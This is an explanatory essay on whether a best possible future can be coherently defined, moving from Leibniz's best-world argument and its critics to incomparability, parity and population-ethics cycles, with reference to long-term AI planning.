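# Whether a Best Possible Future Can Be Coherently Defined

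## What it means to call a whole future the best

A best possible future, if there is one, is a complete course of events at least as good as any other possible one. The idea comes from theologians, who applied it to whole worlds to explain why God made this one. Writers who plan for advanced artificial intelligence now use a version of it when they compare the future humanity is likely to get with the best it could get.

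Leibniz, in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, an abridgement of his 1710 *Theodicy*, held that God chose the best of infinitely many possible worlds and that we live in it. Three centuries later, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, that his own view is close to the claim that if humanity survives this century, the future will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. Both compare the actual course of things with a best one, so both need to explain what the best one is.

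### Leibniz's argument

Leibniz was answering the complaint that God could and should have made a world with less sin and suffering. His answer begins by defining a world, in section 8 of the *Theodicy*, as "the whole succession and the whole agglomeration of all existent things". This definition covers every place and time, so a distant planet or a later age is not a separate world. *Staying Optimistic* (Strickland 2019) points out that it also covers the unending future, including the afterlife. Someone who complains of an earthquake is therefore complaining about one part of the world, and Leibniz denies that a part can be improved without changing the rest. He holds that everything in a world is connected, so removing even the smallest evil would make it a different world.

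There are infinitely many possible worlds, because even if things fill all times and places, they could have filled them in innumerable ways. Not every collection of possible things makes a world, however, because some possible things exclude others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* explains why Leibniz needs this restriction. If any set of possible things counted as a world, and a world's value were the sum of the values of the things in it, the best world would contain everything possible, which Leibniz did not believe.

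God then chooses which world to create. He can create any possible world because he is all-powerful, he knows which is best because he is all-knowing, and he will choose the best because he is perfectly good. This proves only that God would create the best world if there were one. To show that there is one, Leibniz uses the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. If for every world there were a better one, God would have no reason to choose any of them, just as someone who decided to make a sphere of matter might have no reason to make it any particular size. Since God never acts without a reason, he would have created nothing. But a world does exist, so Leibniz concludes that there is a best possible world and that it is ours.

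The same principle has to exclude ties. In *Rethinking Perfection*, Bornholdt (2025) reads it as guaranteeing a uniquely best world. That would suit Leibniz, because if two worlds tied for best, God would have no reason to prefer either. A human planner, however, could choose either of two futures that tied for best.

Leibniz never compares two worlds in this argument. He admits that he cannot, because he would have to compare infinities, and asks the reader to infer that this world is the best from the fact that God chose it. His claim that a best world exists therefore rests entirely on God and the principle of sufficient reason. Critics have long replied that worlds might improve without end. Anyone who speaks of a best future without the theology is making a similar claim but cannot rely on Leibniz's proof.

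### His measure of perfection

Lane (2010), in *Leibniz's Best World Claim Restructured*, quotes Leibniz as saying that the best, or most perfect, world is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". By hypotheses Leibniz means roughly the laws of nature and the conditions from which a world starts. By richness he means variety rather than quantity. For example, a man with a thousand fine copies of Virgil has a poor library, and Midas was less rich when he had only gold.

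Lane tries to define both simplicity and richness exactly. He measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the laws and starting conditions. He measures richness by how easily one can tell the parts of a system apart, an approach he borrows from the physicists Julian Barbour and Lee Smolin. A city of irregular clusters and winding streets scores higher than one of the same size on a uniform grid, because a map showing only a few houses is enough to identify a neighbourhood in the irregular city.

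Exact measures of simplicity and richness still do not give a single ranking of worlds. Lane finds no rule in the formula itself for whether to add the two, divide one by the other, or combine them in some more complicated way. He illustrates the difficulty with a conjecture of the physicist Max Tegmark that more complicated laws produce richer phenomena up to a certain point, beyond which the laws interfere with each other and richness falls. Worlds past this peak can be ruled out, since some world with simpler laws is at least as rich. Before the peak, however, every gain in richness means losing some simplicity, and the two criteria do not determine where to stop. Lane observes that an aircraft designer likewise cannot decide how to trade speed against payload without knowing what the aircraft is for.

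Strickland reports the same gap in the *Theodicy*, where Leibniz does not say whether a world can have the most variety and the most simplicity at once or has to trade them off. Elsewhere in the book Leibniz adds virtue and happiness to what God maximises, so the missing rule would have to weigh those too. Leibniz could leave the weighing to God, but a planner using such a measure has to supply the weights.

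### Worlds, trajectories and feasible futures

A possible world is a complete way things could be, including all of the past, present and future. People who plan for AI don't choose among all possible worlds, because the past is fixed. A world without the 1755 Lisbon earthquake is possible, for example, but no one can bring it about now. Only the trajectory, the complete course of events from now on, is still open. Two worlds with the same past differ only in trajectory, so ranking trajectories is the same as ranking the worlds that share our past.

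Many trajectories are logically possible but physically impossible, such as one in which people travel between galaxies in an afternoon. A feasible future is a trajectory that people could reach from the present under the laws of nature. The distinction matters for whether a best future exists, because logic sets no evident limit on how many happy beings a world could hold, while a civilisation with limited matter and energy within its reach might face one.

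"Best feasible future" also has a looser use. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses the term for a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance that things go at least that well. This definition requires an ordering of futures and a set of probabilities, but it does not require any future to be best in the strict sense.

### Best and maximal

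The ordering starts from the betterness relation, "at least as good as", between futures. If A is at least as good as B, but B is not at least as good as A, then A is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. The ordering is complete if no two futures are incomparable. The relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

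A future is best in a set if it is at least as good as every other future in the set. It is maximal if no other future in the set is better. Every best future is maximal, but a maximal future need not be best, because it may be incomparable with some other future in the set.

In this example, four invented futures are each scored from 0 to 10 for happiness and for knowledge, and one future is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both.

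| Future | Happiness | Knowledge | Which futures are better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 9 | 4 | None |
| Academy | 5 | 9 | None |
| Drift | 4 | 3 | Garden, Academy |
| Ruin | 1 | 1 | Garden, Academy, Drift |

Garden and Academy are both maximal. Neither is best, because Garden has more happiness, Academy has more knowledge, and under the rule more of one cannot make up for less of the other. They are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly happier Garden would be better than Academy, and under this rule it is not.

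A rule for trading the two goods would change the result. If the scores are simply added, Academy is best, with 14 against Garden's 13. If happiness counts twice, Garden is best, with 22 against 19. The futures are the same in both cases, so their order depends only on the weights. Leibniz's two-part measure also needs such a rule to rank worlds like Garden and Academy. Drift and Ruin lose to both under any positive weights, so the ordering still rules out some futures even when it has no best member.

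### An ordering with no top

Completeness does not guarantee a best future either. An endless series of futures could have the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with the nth future having the value n/(n + 1). Ranking them by value gives a complete and transitive ordering. But each future is worse than the next, so none is best or even maximal.

The values have a least upper bound of 1, which means that 1 is the lowest number no future's value exceeds. Some future exceeds any lower number. For example, the thousandth future has a value of 1000/1001, which is above 0.999. But no future in the series has the value 1, so the series has no best future, even though there is an exact limit on how good its futures can be. If one more future with the value 1 were available, it would be the best, so whether there is a best future depends on which futures the set includes.

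The ninth future and all later ones reach at least 90% of the bound. So some futures can be nearly as good as the bound even when no future is the best.

### What an optimality claim needs

A claim that some future is the best has to meet four conditions.

1. There is a definite set of futures. "Best" always means best among some alternatives, and a future that comes first among those confined to the solar system may do badly once the set includes futures that spread across a galaxy. A speaker who does not fix the set has not yet made a claim that anyone could test.

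2. The futures are comparable. Strictly, the candidate for best has to be comparable with every rival, while the rivals may be incomparable among themselves. Even this is demanding when the things to compare are whole courses of history. Leibniz had a further difficulty, which Bornholdt describes: on his view no number can measure the size of an infinite world, and so the world is not, strictly speaking, a whole. He nevertheless ranked worlds by their degree of perfection.

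3. There are no cycles. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then each of the three has something above it and none can be best. Transitivity excludes this, since it would make A better than C as well. A cycle among poor futures would leave room for a best one above them, but nobody could then assign every future a number that agreed with the ordering.

4. Some future reaches the top. The series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 meets the other three conditions and fails this one.

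If the set of futures is finite, a complete and transitive ordering guarantees that at least one is best, meaning at least as good as every other. We can find one by comparing any two futures, keeping the better one (or either, if they tie), and comparing it with another until none is left. With infinitely many futures, this procedure may never finish, so the existence of a best future needs a separate argument. Because Leibniz believed in infinitely many possible worlds, he needed the principle of sufficient reason to argue that one was best.

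### Ranking futures and ranking actions

Leibniz's God decrees a whole sequence of events at once, knowing every detail of it, but people choose actions, each of which may lead to any of several futures. The usual way to rank actions is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

This requires knowing how much better one future is than another, not only which is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill derive these quantities from comparisons between gambles. On their definition, eutopia (a future at least nearly as good as the best feasible one) is more than twice as good as another future if and only if it would be better to toss a fair coin, with eutopia on heads and extinction in the near future on tails, than to get the other future for certain. The betterness relation must then rank uncertain prospects as well as futures, which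 is a much stronger requirement.

In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the better of two options depends on how much a "common-sense utopia" (a happy, free and abundant society of a hundred billion people) is worth compared with eutopia. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Eutopia is assigned a value of 1, extinction 0 and dystopia −1. Common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 on one moral view, because a far larger civilisation could contain so much more value, and 0.8 on another. The upside-focused option has the higher expected value on the first view, and the safety-focused option has the higher expected value on the second.

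| Value of common-sense utopia | Expected value, safety-focused | Expected value, upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The two views rank the four futures in the same order, from eutopia down to dystopia, but they imply different choices. On the view that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the better action is the one far less likely to produce the best outcome.

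Claims about the optimal date to launch superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, are rankings of actions in this sense. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates such dates considering only the interests of people who already exist. In his online post of the paper, he cautions that other factors would also bear on which timeline is best all things considered.

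Ranking actions can be easier than ranking futures. Suppose a precaution moves ten percentage points of probability from dystopia to common-sense utopia and changes nothing else. Anyone who ranks actions by expected value and thinks common-sense utopia is better than dystopia should favour the precaution, whether or not a best future exists.

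## The argument that every world could be better

Critics of Leibniz have long compared the best world to the greatest whole number. There is no greatest whole number, because adding 1 always gives a greater one, and they think there is no best world, because every world could be better. Their argument has two premises.

1. For any possible world, there is another that differs from it by some added good or some improvement.
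2. The world with the addition or improvement is better than the world without it.

If both premises are true, every possible world has a better one, so no world is best or even maximal. The argument does not depend on God, and it would also apply to trajectories if the premises held for them.

### From Aquinas to Adams

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that God could make another, better universe by adding things to this one, but could not make this one better by improving the things it already contains. In *Whether God can do better than what He does?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that God can't make a thing better in its essence, just as he can't make the number four greater, because a greater number would not be four. God can make a man wiser or more virtuous, however, and he can always make something else that is better than any given thing. But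 the goodness of the universe lies in the order of the things in it, so improving one of them would spoil the proportion, as overtightening one string spoils the melody of a harp.

So Aquinas accepts the argument for additions and rejects it for improvements to single things. Keltz (2016), in *Aquinas and the Problem of No Best World*, traces this to Aquinas's view that God creates in order to communicate his infinite goodness, which no created world can represent completely. Keltz borrows a comparison from the philosopher Norman Kretzmann, in which someone tries to represent a geometer's perfectly straight line with pencil dots. More dots in the right places improve the picture, and there is always room for another dot, so no picture is the best one. The fact that every picture falls short of the line would not be enough to show this, since the whole numbers up to 100 all fall short of 101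 and 100 is still the greatest of them.

Modern versions of the argument are based on the amount of happiness or the number of people in a world. *God and Possible Worlds*, a survey of the recent literature by Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, begins with George Schlesinger, who wrote about the "degree of desirability of a state", which depends on what kind of being someone is and how far their wants are satisfied. Satisfying every want would not maximise it, because God could have made a higher kind of being. Schlesinger concluded that the degree has no upper limit and that God cannot have a duty to maximise it. He claimed only that no world is best in this respect, and allowed that one might be best in others. Anders Kraal replies that the degree may well have a limit, and that Schlesinger has no right to assume that the best world would contain humans.

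In 1974, Alvin Plantinga suggested that for any world of happy people, there could be another with more of them, so there might be no best world. Richard Swinburne argued more firmly five years later that a world always gets better with more conscious beings who enjoy it. Stephen Grover and Daniel Cohen object that Swinburne's reasoning leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. By Swinburne's rule, a world of a billion very happy people improves if many others are added whose lives are barely worth living. Evening out the two groups' well-being, so that the worse-off gain more in total than the better-off lose, also looks like an improvement. Repeating these steps leads to a world of, say, ten trillion people with lives barely worth living, which would have to be better than the original world.

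That is a good reason to doubt that every extra life worth living makes a world better. It does not refute a version of the argument that adds only people as happy as those already there. Kraay and colleagues report that Bruce Langtry worked out an argument based on adding people that he thinks escapes the paradox, although he suspects it rests on another mistake, inferring something about the whole world from what is true of its parts.

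To show that every world could be better, an argument that counts people must also cover worlds without any. Kraal points out that Plantinga and Swinburne ignore these worlds, and an endless series of ever more populous worlds doesn't show that an unpopulated one could be better. Strickland objects that Plantinga and Swinburne consider only one good. Even if happiness could grow forever, more of it might reduce something else that makes a world good, so he thinks it is an open question whether there is a best world.

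Robert Adams claims less than Swinburne in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972). He asks why there could not be a better world for every possible world. He sees no good reason to believe in a best one, but he doesn't claim to prove that there is none, and he assumes that there is one for the rest of the paper. In a footnote, he discusses Leibniz's view that God would have created nothing if there were no best world. Adams replies that creating nothing is also one of God's options, and surely a worse one than creating some of the worlds he could have made, so God could not avoid choosing less than the best by refusing to create. Leibniz can still say that God would have no sufficient reason to pick any particular world, but he would then have to explain what reason God would have for creating nothing.

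### Leibniz and Kant on the greatest number

Leibniz answered the comparison with numbers in section 195 of the *Theodicy*, which Bornholdt quotes. He agrees that for any creature there could be a more perfect one, but denies that this is true of the universe, because it goes on forever and even the smallest particle of matter contains infinitely many creatures. Adding 1 to a finite number gives a larger number, but Leibniz thinks an infinite world has no size that an extra creature could increase, just as nobody can say whether an infinite number is odd or even.

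Bornholdt reads this as exposing a fallacy of composition, which assumes that what is true of each part is true of the whole. For example, every brick in a wall may be light even though the wall is heavy. He admits that it isn't entirely clear how the difference between a world and the things in it blocks the argument. He thinks it doesn't have to be, because any plausible reason to doubt the step from parts to whole leaves the critic without a proof.

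That is a fair defence of Leibniz, but it gives no reason to believe that a best world exists. It is also hard to see how something without a size can be more or less perfect. And his answer does not help anyone who thinks the future is finite, since a finite future has a size.

Immanuel Kant, who defended Leibniz's optimism early in his career, answered the argument without assuming an infinite world. In his 1759 essay *An Attempt at Some Reflections on Optimism*, he measures a world's perfection by its degree of reality, or roughly how much positive being it has. There is no greatest finite number, because any finite number can be increased, but Kant argues that a world has a more definite limit. No created world can be self-sufficient, for instance, or have the power to create, because only God has these perfections. Since every world lacks them, there is a fixed gap between God and any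 world, and the best world is the one just below that gap.

Kant has shown at most that there is a gap between God and every possible world, which does not prove that one world is the best. Suppose that possible worlds have the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and that God's perfection has the value 2. Every world is then more than 1 below God, but none is the best. According to the survey by Kraay and colleagues, Bruce Reichenbach similarly holds that worlds get better without end and come ever closer to God's perfection. David Basinger replied that an omniscient God could identify the best world. Reichenbach answered that even an omniscient being cannot identify the largest whole number. He is right that knowing everything would not help God find a best world if there isn't one.

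Kant also replied to the objection that two worlds might tie for best. He argued that reality comes in only one kind and varies only in amount. If two worlds differ, then, one must be more limited than the other, and so have less reality and be less perfect.

This works only if everything good about a world is an amount of the same thing and worlds differ in nothing else. In the earlier example, Garden scored 9 for happiness and 4 for knowledge. If Academy had scored 5 and 8, both would have totaled 13, but Kant does not allow for the fact that they would still have been different futures, each lacking something the other had.

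*On The Necessity Of The Best Possible World*, by Strickland, discusses a more recent argument about ties. Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz imagine two worlds that differ only in whether Smith has spaghetti or linguini for dinner, and he enjoys both equally. They conclude that there could be many equally good worlds with none better. Strickland doubts that two worlds could differ only in someone's dinner. Small differences tend to multiply, so the two histories would probably diverge and differ in value. That makes this kind of tie less likely, but it doesn't rule out ties between worlds with quite different histories.

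### Crusius's three criticisms

Christian August Crusius (1715–1775), a German philosopher and Pietist, criticized the idea of a best possible world in both Leibniz's and Christian Wolff's versions. Wolff adopted Leibniz's doctrine but thought that the world consists of a finite number of things, whereas Leibniz thought it was infinite. Bornholdt finds three criticisms in Crusius, and the strength of one depends on this difference.

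Crusius argues that perfection has no maximum. Every world is finite, while God can always create more creatures, pursue more purposes and give each creature more perfection. Wherever God stops, he could have gone further, so his stopping point has to be arbitrary. Bornholdt judges that this criticism succeeds against Wolff, who conceives of the world as a very large object of the same sort as the things in it. If an apple can always be better, there is no obvious reason why such a world can't.

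The argument fails against Leibniz because his world is infinite. Crusius tries to rule this out by arguing that an infinite number is contradictory, because adding to a number or subtracting from it should change it, but an infinite number would stay the same. Mathematicians now accept this as an ordinary property of infinite collections. Bornholdt adds that Crusius himself allowed for the infinite, since he saw no reason to think that the acts of God's understanding are finite in number.

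Crusius also considered a possible defence of Wolff, that there may be infinitely many possible creatures but only finitely many good combinations of them, one of which is the best. He answered that the number of combinations grows without limit as God adds creatures. Three things can stand in 6 orders, for example, and ten things in 3,628,800. But a larger number of arrangements need not include a better one. Bornholdt compares perfection to a crop that grows better with fertiliser up to a certain amount, after which more damages the roots. Crusius has no answer to this, so even his success against Wolff depends on assuming that perfections simply add up.

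His next criticism is that nobody could show which world is the best. Even if God has already settled on a main purpose, many different means might serve it equally well, since God could use any of countless similar creatures, and the differences between other means might cancel out or be irrelevant to the purpose. Several worlds could then be equally good. Leibniz and Wolff both rule this out by the principle of sufficient reason, so whether the world is finite or infinite makes no difference here. Crusius limits the principle. He says that a free choice must have reasons, but that those reasons need not determine it, so God can simply choose one of several equally good worlds. Bornholdt thinks this criticism succeeds against both Leibniz and Wolff because the principle they rely on is so doubtful. It does succeed against their claim that a single world is the best, but a planner who would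 be content with any unsurpassed future can accept that several are equally good.

The last criticism is that a world may not be a fixed object of choice. For Leibniz and Wolff, a world in which one person had acted differently would be another world. Crusius thinks that the same world could have gone differently, provided that its main purposes and the kinds of things in it stayed the same. He holds that a world exists so that free creatures can act in it, and that they help to make it as it goes along. God therefore does not choose from a set of finished worlds. Bornholdt suggests picturing this with a model by the philosopher Storrs McCall, in which many timelines branch from the present and there is no fact yet about which of them people will follow.

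Bornholdt says the strength of this argument against Leibniz or Wolff depends on whether one accepts Crusius's theology, in which a world must contain free creatures. Someone who thinks of a world as a complete history can resist the argument, because what Crusius calls one world is then a set of many such histories, and one can still ask which of them would be best. But Crusius's picture does fit the position of a human planner, who chooses an action and leaves much to be settled by what other people freely do.

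In *God and the Best*, Langtry (1996) reaches a related result without giving up complete worlds. He distinguishes a maximal world from a "prime" world, one that God can bring about when he cannot bring about a better one. He assumes that a maximal world would contain many free and morally right choices and no wrong ones. If God's goodness required him to bring about such a world whenever he could, nobody would be free to do wrong, and the right choices would not be free in the way the world requires. From this and some further premises, he concludes that God cannot bring about a maximal world. The argument depends on disputed views about freedom, but the distinction is useful without them. The best possible world and the best world that somebody can bring about may be different, and one could exist without the other. Langtry thinks that the available arguments do not settle whether any world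 is maximal.

### Whether value keeps rising

The argument rules out a best world only if adding goods keeps raising the value of the whole. Suppose that a world with n goods of some kind has the value 10n − n², because the goods increasingly interfere with one another. Four goods give a value of 24, five give 25, and six give 24 again. The best world in this series has five goods, even though more could always be added.

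Bornholdt calls this the law of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns don't guarantee a best world. If the values of successive worlds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on, the first gain is 1/6, the next is 1/12, and the gains keep shrinking, yet every world is worse than the next. Such a series has a best world only if the gains eventually stop or turn into losses.

Improving one part of a world may cause losses elsewhere, because the parts have to fit together. *The Global/Local Distinction Vindicates Leibniz's Theodicy* (Franklin 2022) discusses a world that seems obviously possible and obviously better than ours, in which everything is the same except that someone does not stub their toe. If the laws of nature and everything before the accident were the same, the toe would still hit the table. Removing the pain would require changing the laws or the past, which would change other things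 as well.

Franklin, a mathematician, gives piano tuning as one of several examples of things that are possible in each part but impossible in the whole. The notes of an octave have frequencies in the ratio 2 to 1, and those of a fifth, the next most harmonious interval, have the ratio 3 to 2. A tuner can make any single fifth exact. But twelve exact fifths in a row multiply the frequency by about 129.7, while the seven octaves that should end on the same key multiply it by 128, so making every fifth exact puts the octaves out of tune. The usual solution keeps the octaves exact and makes every fifth slightly flat, so improving one interval makes another worse.

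This is a good answer to people who imagine removing one evil and changing nothing else. It doesn't prove that every possible improvement would make something else worse, as Leibniz's claim about our world requires. It is also a weaker answer to proposals to add something good to the world than to proposals to improve what is already there. A happy planet too far away to affect anyone else would not upset any balance, unless balance is part of what makes a world good. Kraay avoids the problem by suggesting that God would create a multiverse containing every universe worth creating, which would leave nothing worthwhile to add.

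### When the additions run out

An omnipotent God can always make another planet, but a civilisation is limited to the resources it can reach. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, Leibniz recommends achieving the greatest effect with the least means, and his example is building on a particular plot of ground. Because the plot is fixed, enlarging one room eventually means shrinking another.

The same may be true of feasible futures. Suppose a civilisation can use 1,000 units of energy in total and each life worth living needs at least 10. It can then support at most 100 such lives. A world with 101 is logically possible but not feasible for this civilisation, so Plantinga's series stops. Better lives may also need more energy, and once the civilisation has used it all, improving one life means taking energy from something else. If the matter, energy and time within humanity's reach are limited,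 the claim that something could always be added is false of feasible futures, even if it is true of possible worlds.

That removes one argument against a best feasible future but does not show that such a future exists. Suppose the same civilisation also wants to send a signal to other stars. Each unit of energy it spends on its own people is worth 1. Any amount of energy above zero is enough to send the signal, which is worth 50 however faint it is.

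| Energy spent on the signal | Energy left for people | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 999 | 1,049 |
| 0.1 | 999.9 | 1,049.9 |
| 0.01 | 999.99 | 1,049.99 |

The less the civilisation spends on the signal, the better, but if it spends nothing, it loses the 50. The total can get as close to 1,050 as one likes but cannot reach it, so no plan is best, even though the civilisation never has more than 1,000 units. If sending a signal took at least 0.01 units, spending exactly that amount would be best. Whether there is a best plan depends on whether there is a smallest amount that works, not on the size of the energy supply.

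A limited supply can also leave no best option when time is unlimited. Suppose a civilisation has one store of fuel, and technology improves so that using it in century n is worth 2 − 1/n. Waiting another century is always better, but never using the fuel is worth nothing, so no date is best. If the fuel decayed after the hundredth century, that century would be the best time to use it, with a value of 1.99.

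If energy, space and time were all limited and came in smallest units, there would be only finitely many feasible futures, and a complete and transitive ordering of them would guarantee a best one. If they can be divided without end, there are infinitely many ways to share out even a single unit of energy, and a limit on the total does not settle whether one of them is best.

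## Worlds that cannot be put in a single order

A finite set of futures has a best member if the ordering is complete and transitive. But an ordering can be incomplete with only two futures and cyclic with only three. Either failure can leave a small set with no best future, even if no future in it could be improved without end.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose two feasible futures have the same number of people, all living equally long. In the first, called Observatory, people understand the universe extremely well but have few close friends. In the second, called Village, people know much less but have deep and lasting friendships. Someone might compare the two carefully, judge that neither is better, and conclude that they are equally good.

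The small-improvement argument is an objection to that conclusion. Observatory+ is a world exactly like Observatory except that its astronomers solve one more problem. Three judgements seem right.

1. Neither Observatory nor Village is better than the other.
2. Observatory+ is better than Observatory.
3. Observatory+ is not better than Village.

If Observatory and Village were equally good, anything better than Observatory would also be better than Village. Observatory+ would then be better than Village, which contradicts the third judgement. So if all three judgements are true, Observatory and Village are incomparable.

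The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates the argument with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but slightly improving the legal career doesn't seem to make it better than the musical one. Decision theorists were already applying a version of the argument to preferences in the 1950s.

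Someone who thinks Observatory and Village are equally good could reject the third judgement and say that one more solved problem would make one better than the other, just as one extra gram tips a scale balancing two loads of exactly a tonne. That is hard to believe about two whole civilisations, but it isn't contradictory.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Perhaps one of the judgements is false and we don't know which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Regan holds that if any two things are specified well enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. On his view the ordering of futures is complete, so any finite set has a best future (or several that tie). The only difficulty is finding it, which gives a planner a reason to keep investigating. But a planner could know the full history of two futures and still be unable to rank them, and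 it is hard to say what else there would be to learn. Regan could answer that the planner might know everything that happens in a future without knowing how good it is.

Broome, in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, argues that in such cases the comparison is vague. He points out that colours can be like this too, since two colours may not seem equally red even though neither seems redder. In his best-known argument, he holds one option fixed and varies the other. Here, we can hold Village fixed and line up versions of Observatory from the most ignorant, which are worse than Village, to the most knowledgeable, which are better. Some versions in between don't seem better or worse than Village. Either it is false that any of these is better or worse than Village, or it is neither true nor false.

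Broome argues for the latter with what he calls the collapsing principle. On this principle, if it is false that Village is better than some version of Observatory, and not false that this version is better than Village, then this version is better. Suppose there were a middle zone where both comparisons were false. "Better" is vague, so the zone should have a blurred upper edge, where it is false that Village is better but unclear whether Observatory is. By the collapsing principle, Observatory would be better in all of those cases, so the edge would be sharp after all. Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle, and Broome describes two arguments in his more recent chapter as inconclusive. In *Incommensurability as vagueness*, Elson (2017) defends the view without the principle, because vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases.

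If Broome is right, there may be a best future although no particular future is definitely the best. On one common account of vagueness, a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose every acceptable way of making "better" precise ranks Observatory and Village, but some rank Observatory first and others rank Village first. Then it is true that one of the two is best, but neither "Observatory is best" nor "Village is best" is true. A planner told to aim for the best future would not know which to aim for, and no further discovery would help.

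In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) tries to explain hard cases of this kind by proposing a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks neither ignorance nor vagueness explains them. She calls the fourth relation being on a par. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity. Neither was more creative, and their work is too different for them to have been exactly equally creative, but Chang thinks we can still compare them.

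To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this is like arguing that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. He thinks "comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap". Chang denies that it is.

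Chang does not count futures on a par as incomparable, but the earlier definition does, so under that definition parity makes the ordering incomplete. If Observatory and Village are on a par and are the only futures, both are maximal and neither is best. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may reasonably prefer either. Two planners could then aim for different futures without either being mistaken.

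### Incomparable worlds and God's choice

Kraay (2011) argues in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and God's Choice of a World* that if some worlds are incomparable, God may have no rational way to choose among them. One of the two ways he considers that worlds could be incomparable is that the standards of value might have been different. Descartes seems to have held that God's will determines what is good. If God could have willed otherwise, each world would have to be judged by its own standard, and worlds with different standards could not be ranked together. Kraay concludes that "best of all possible worlds" would then refer to nothing.

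Worlds could also be incomparable under a single standard. Kraay adapts William Mann's story of Teresa, who can either serve the dying poor in Calcutta or have a successful career in opera. Mann thinks neither life is better, and that one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* wouldn't make the opera career better than the life of service. Kraay suggests that two worlds that differ only in which life Teresa leads may also be incomparable.

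Kraay and colleagues report several objections to Mann. Stephen Grover argues that a choice between incomparable options need not be a choice between incomparable worlds, and that two worlds we can't compare directly might be comparable through a third. He also thinks that agonising over a hard choice suggests we believe there is a right answer. Strickland's doubt about worlds that differ only in someone's dinner applies here too, since Teresa's choice would affect many lives besides her own.

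Langtry sorts worlds into groups whose members can all be compared with each other, and thinks God would choose an unsurpassed world from a group that has one. Kraay objects that God would have no grounds for choosing between the top worlds of two such groups, because he assumes that only a comparison between options can justify a choice. This would be a problem for the view that God is perfectly rational. Myron Penner replies that choosing without grounds is no defect in God if nobody could avoid it. Kraay answers that Penner is assuming a perfectly rational chooser of worlds is possible. Planners don't claim to be perfect, so they can accept that their choice between two maximal futures is partly arbitrary, but they still need some way to make it.

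Kraay also mentions a case in which incomparability would not rule out a best world. A Ford Focus and a Chevy Aveo might be incomparable while a Toyota Matrix is better than both. In the same way, a future with all the knowledge of Observatory and all the friendship of Village would be better than either. Kraay thinks anyone who believes in such a world should give a reason for it. A reason may be hard to find when resources are limited, since time spent on astronomy can't be spent with friends.

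### The mere addition paradox

Incomparability leaves the order of two futures unsettled. In a cycle, every comparison has a clear answer, but the answers can't be combined into a single ranking. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. The version below adapts numbers from Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015). A life at any level above 0 is worth living, though only just at levels 1 and 3, and a life at level 100 is excellent.

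| Population | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101, 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| B | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

A+ seems better than A. The original ten billion people are slightly happier in A+, and the additional people have lives worth living and harm nobody by existing.

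B seems better than A+. Both have a trillion people, but B has more welfare in total and on average, and shares it equally.

World A seems better than world B, because everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in B has a life barely worth living. Anyone who denies this accepts the repugnant conclusion, which Grover and Cohen drew from Swinburne's rule.

These three judgements form a cycle. Whichever population we pick, another is better, so none of them is best and none is even maximal. This is worse than the case of Observatory and Village, where a planner could at least choose a future that no other is better than.

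If "better than" is transitive, at least one judgement must be false. Ranking populations by total welfare puts B first, so A is not better than B. Ranking them by average welfare puts A first, then B, then A+, so A+ is worse than A. Both rankings are complete and have a best member, but each contradicts a judgement that many people find obvious. Theories that limit how much value a future can have, such as the Saturation View, offer other ways to resolve the conflict.

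### Spectrum arguments

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that cycles also arise from long series of small changes. Suppose one life includes a year of agony at intensity 100, and a second includes two years of pain at 99. The second seems worse, because the pain is almost as bad and lasts twice as long. Four years at 98 seem worse still. After 99 such steps, the pain has an intensity of 1, like a mild itch, and lasts about 6 × 10²⁹ years. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, the itch is worse than the year of agony. Rachels and Temkin found that impossible to believe. If the life with the itch is better than the one with the agony, the hundred lives form a cycle, and none is maximal.

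Populations can form the same kind of series. We start with a billion people who have excellent lives, then repeatedly double the population while making each life slightly worse, until we have an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

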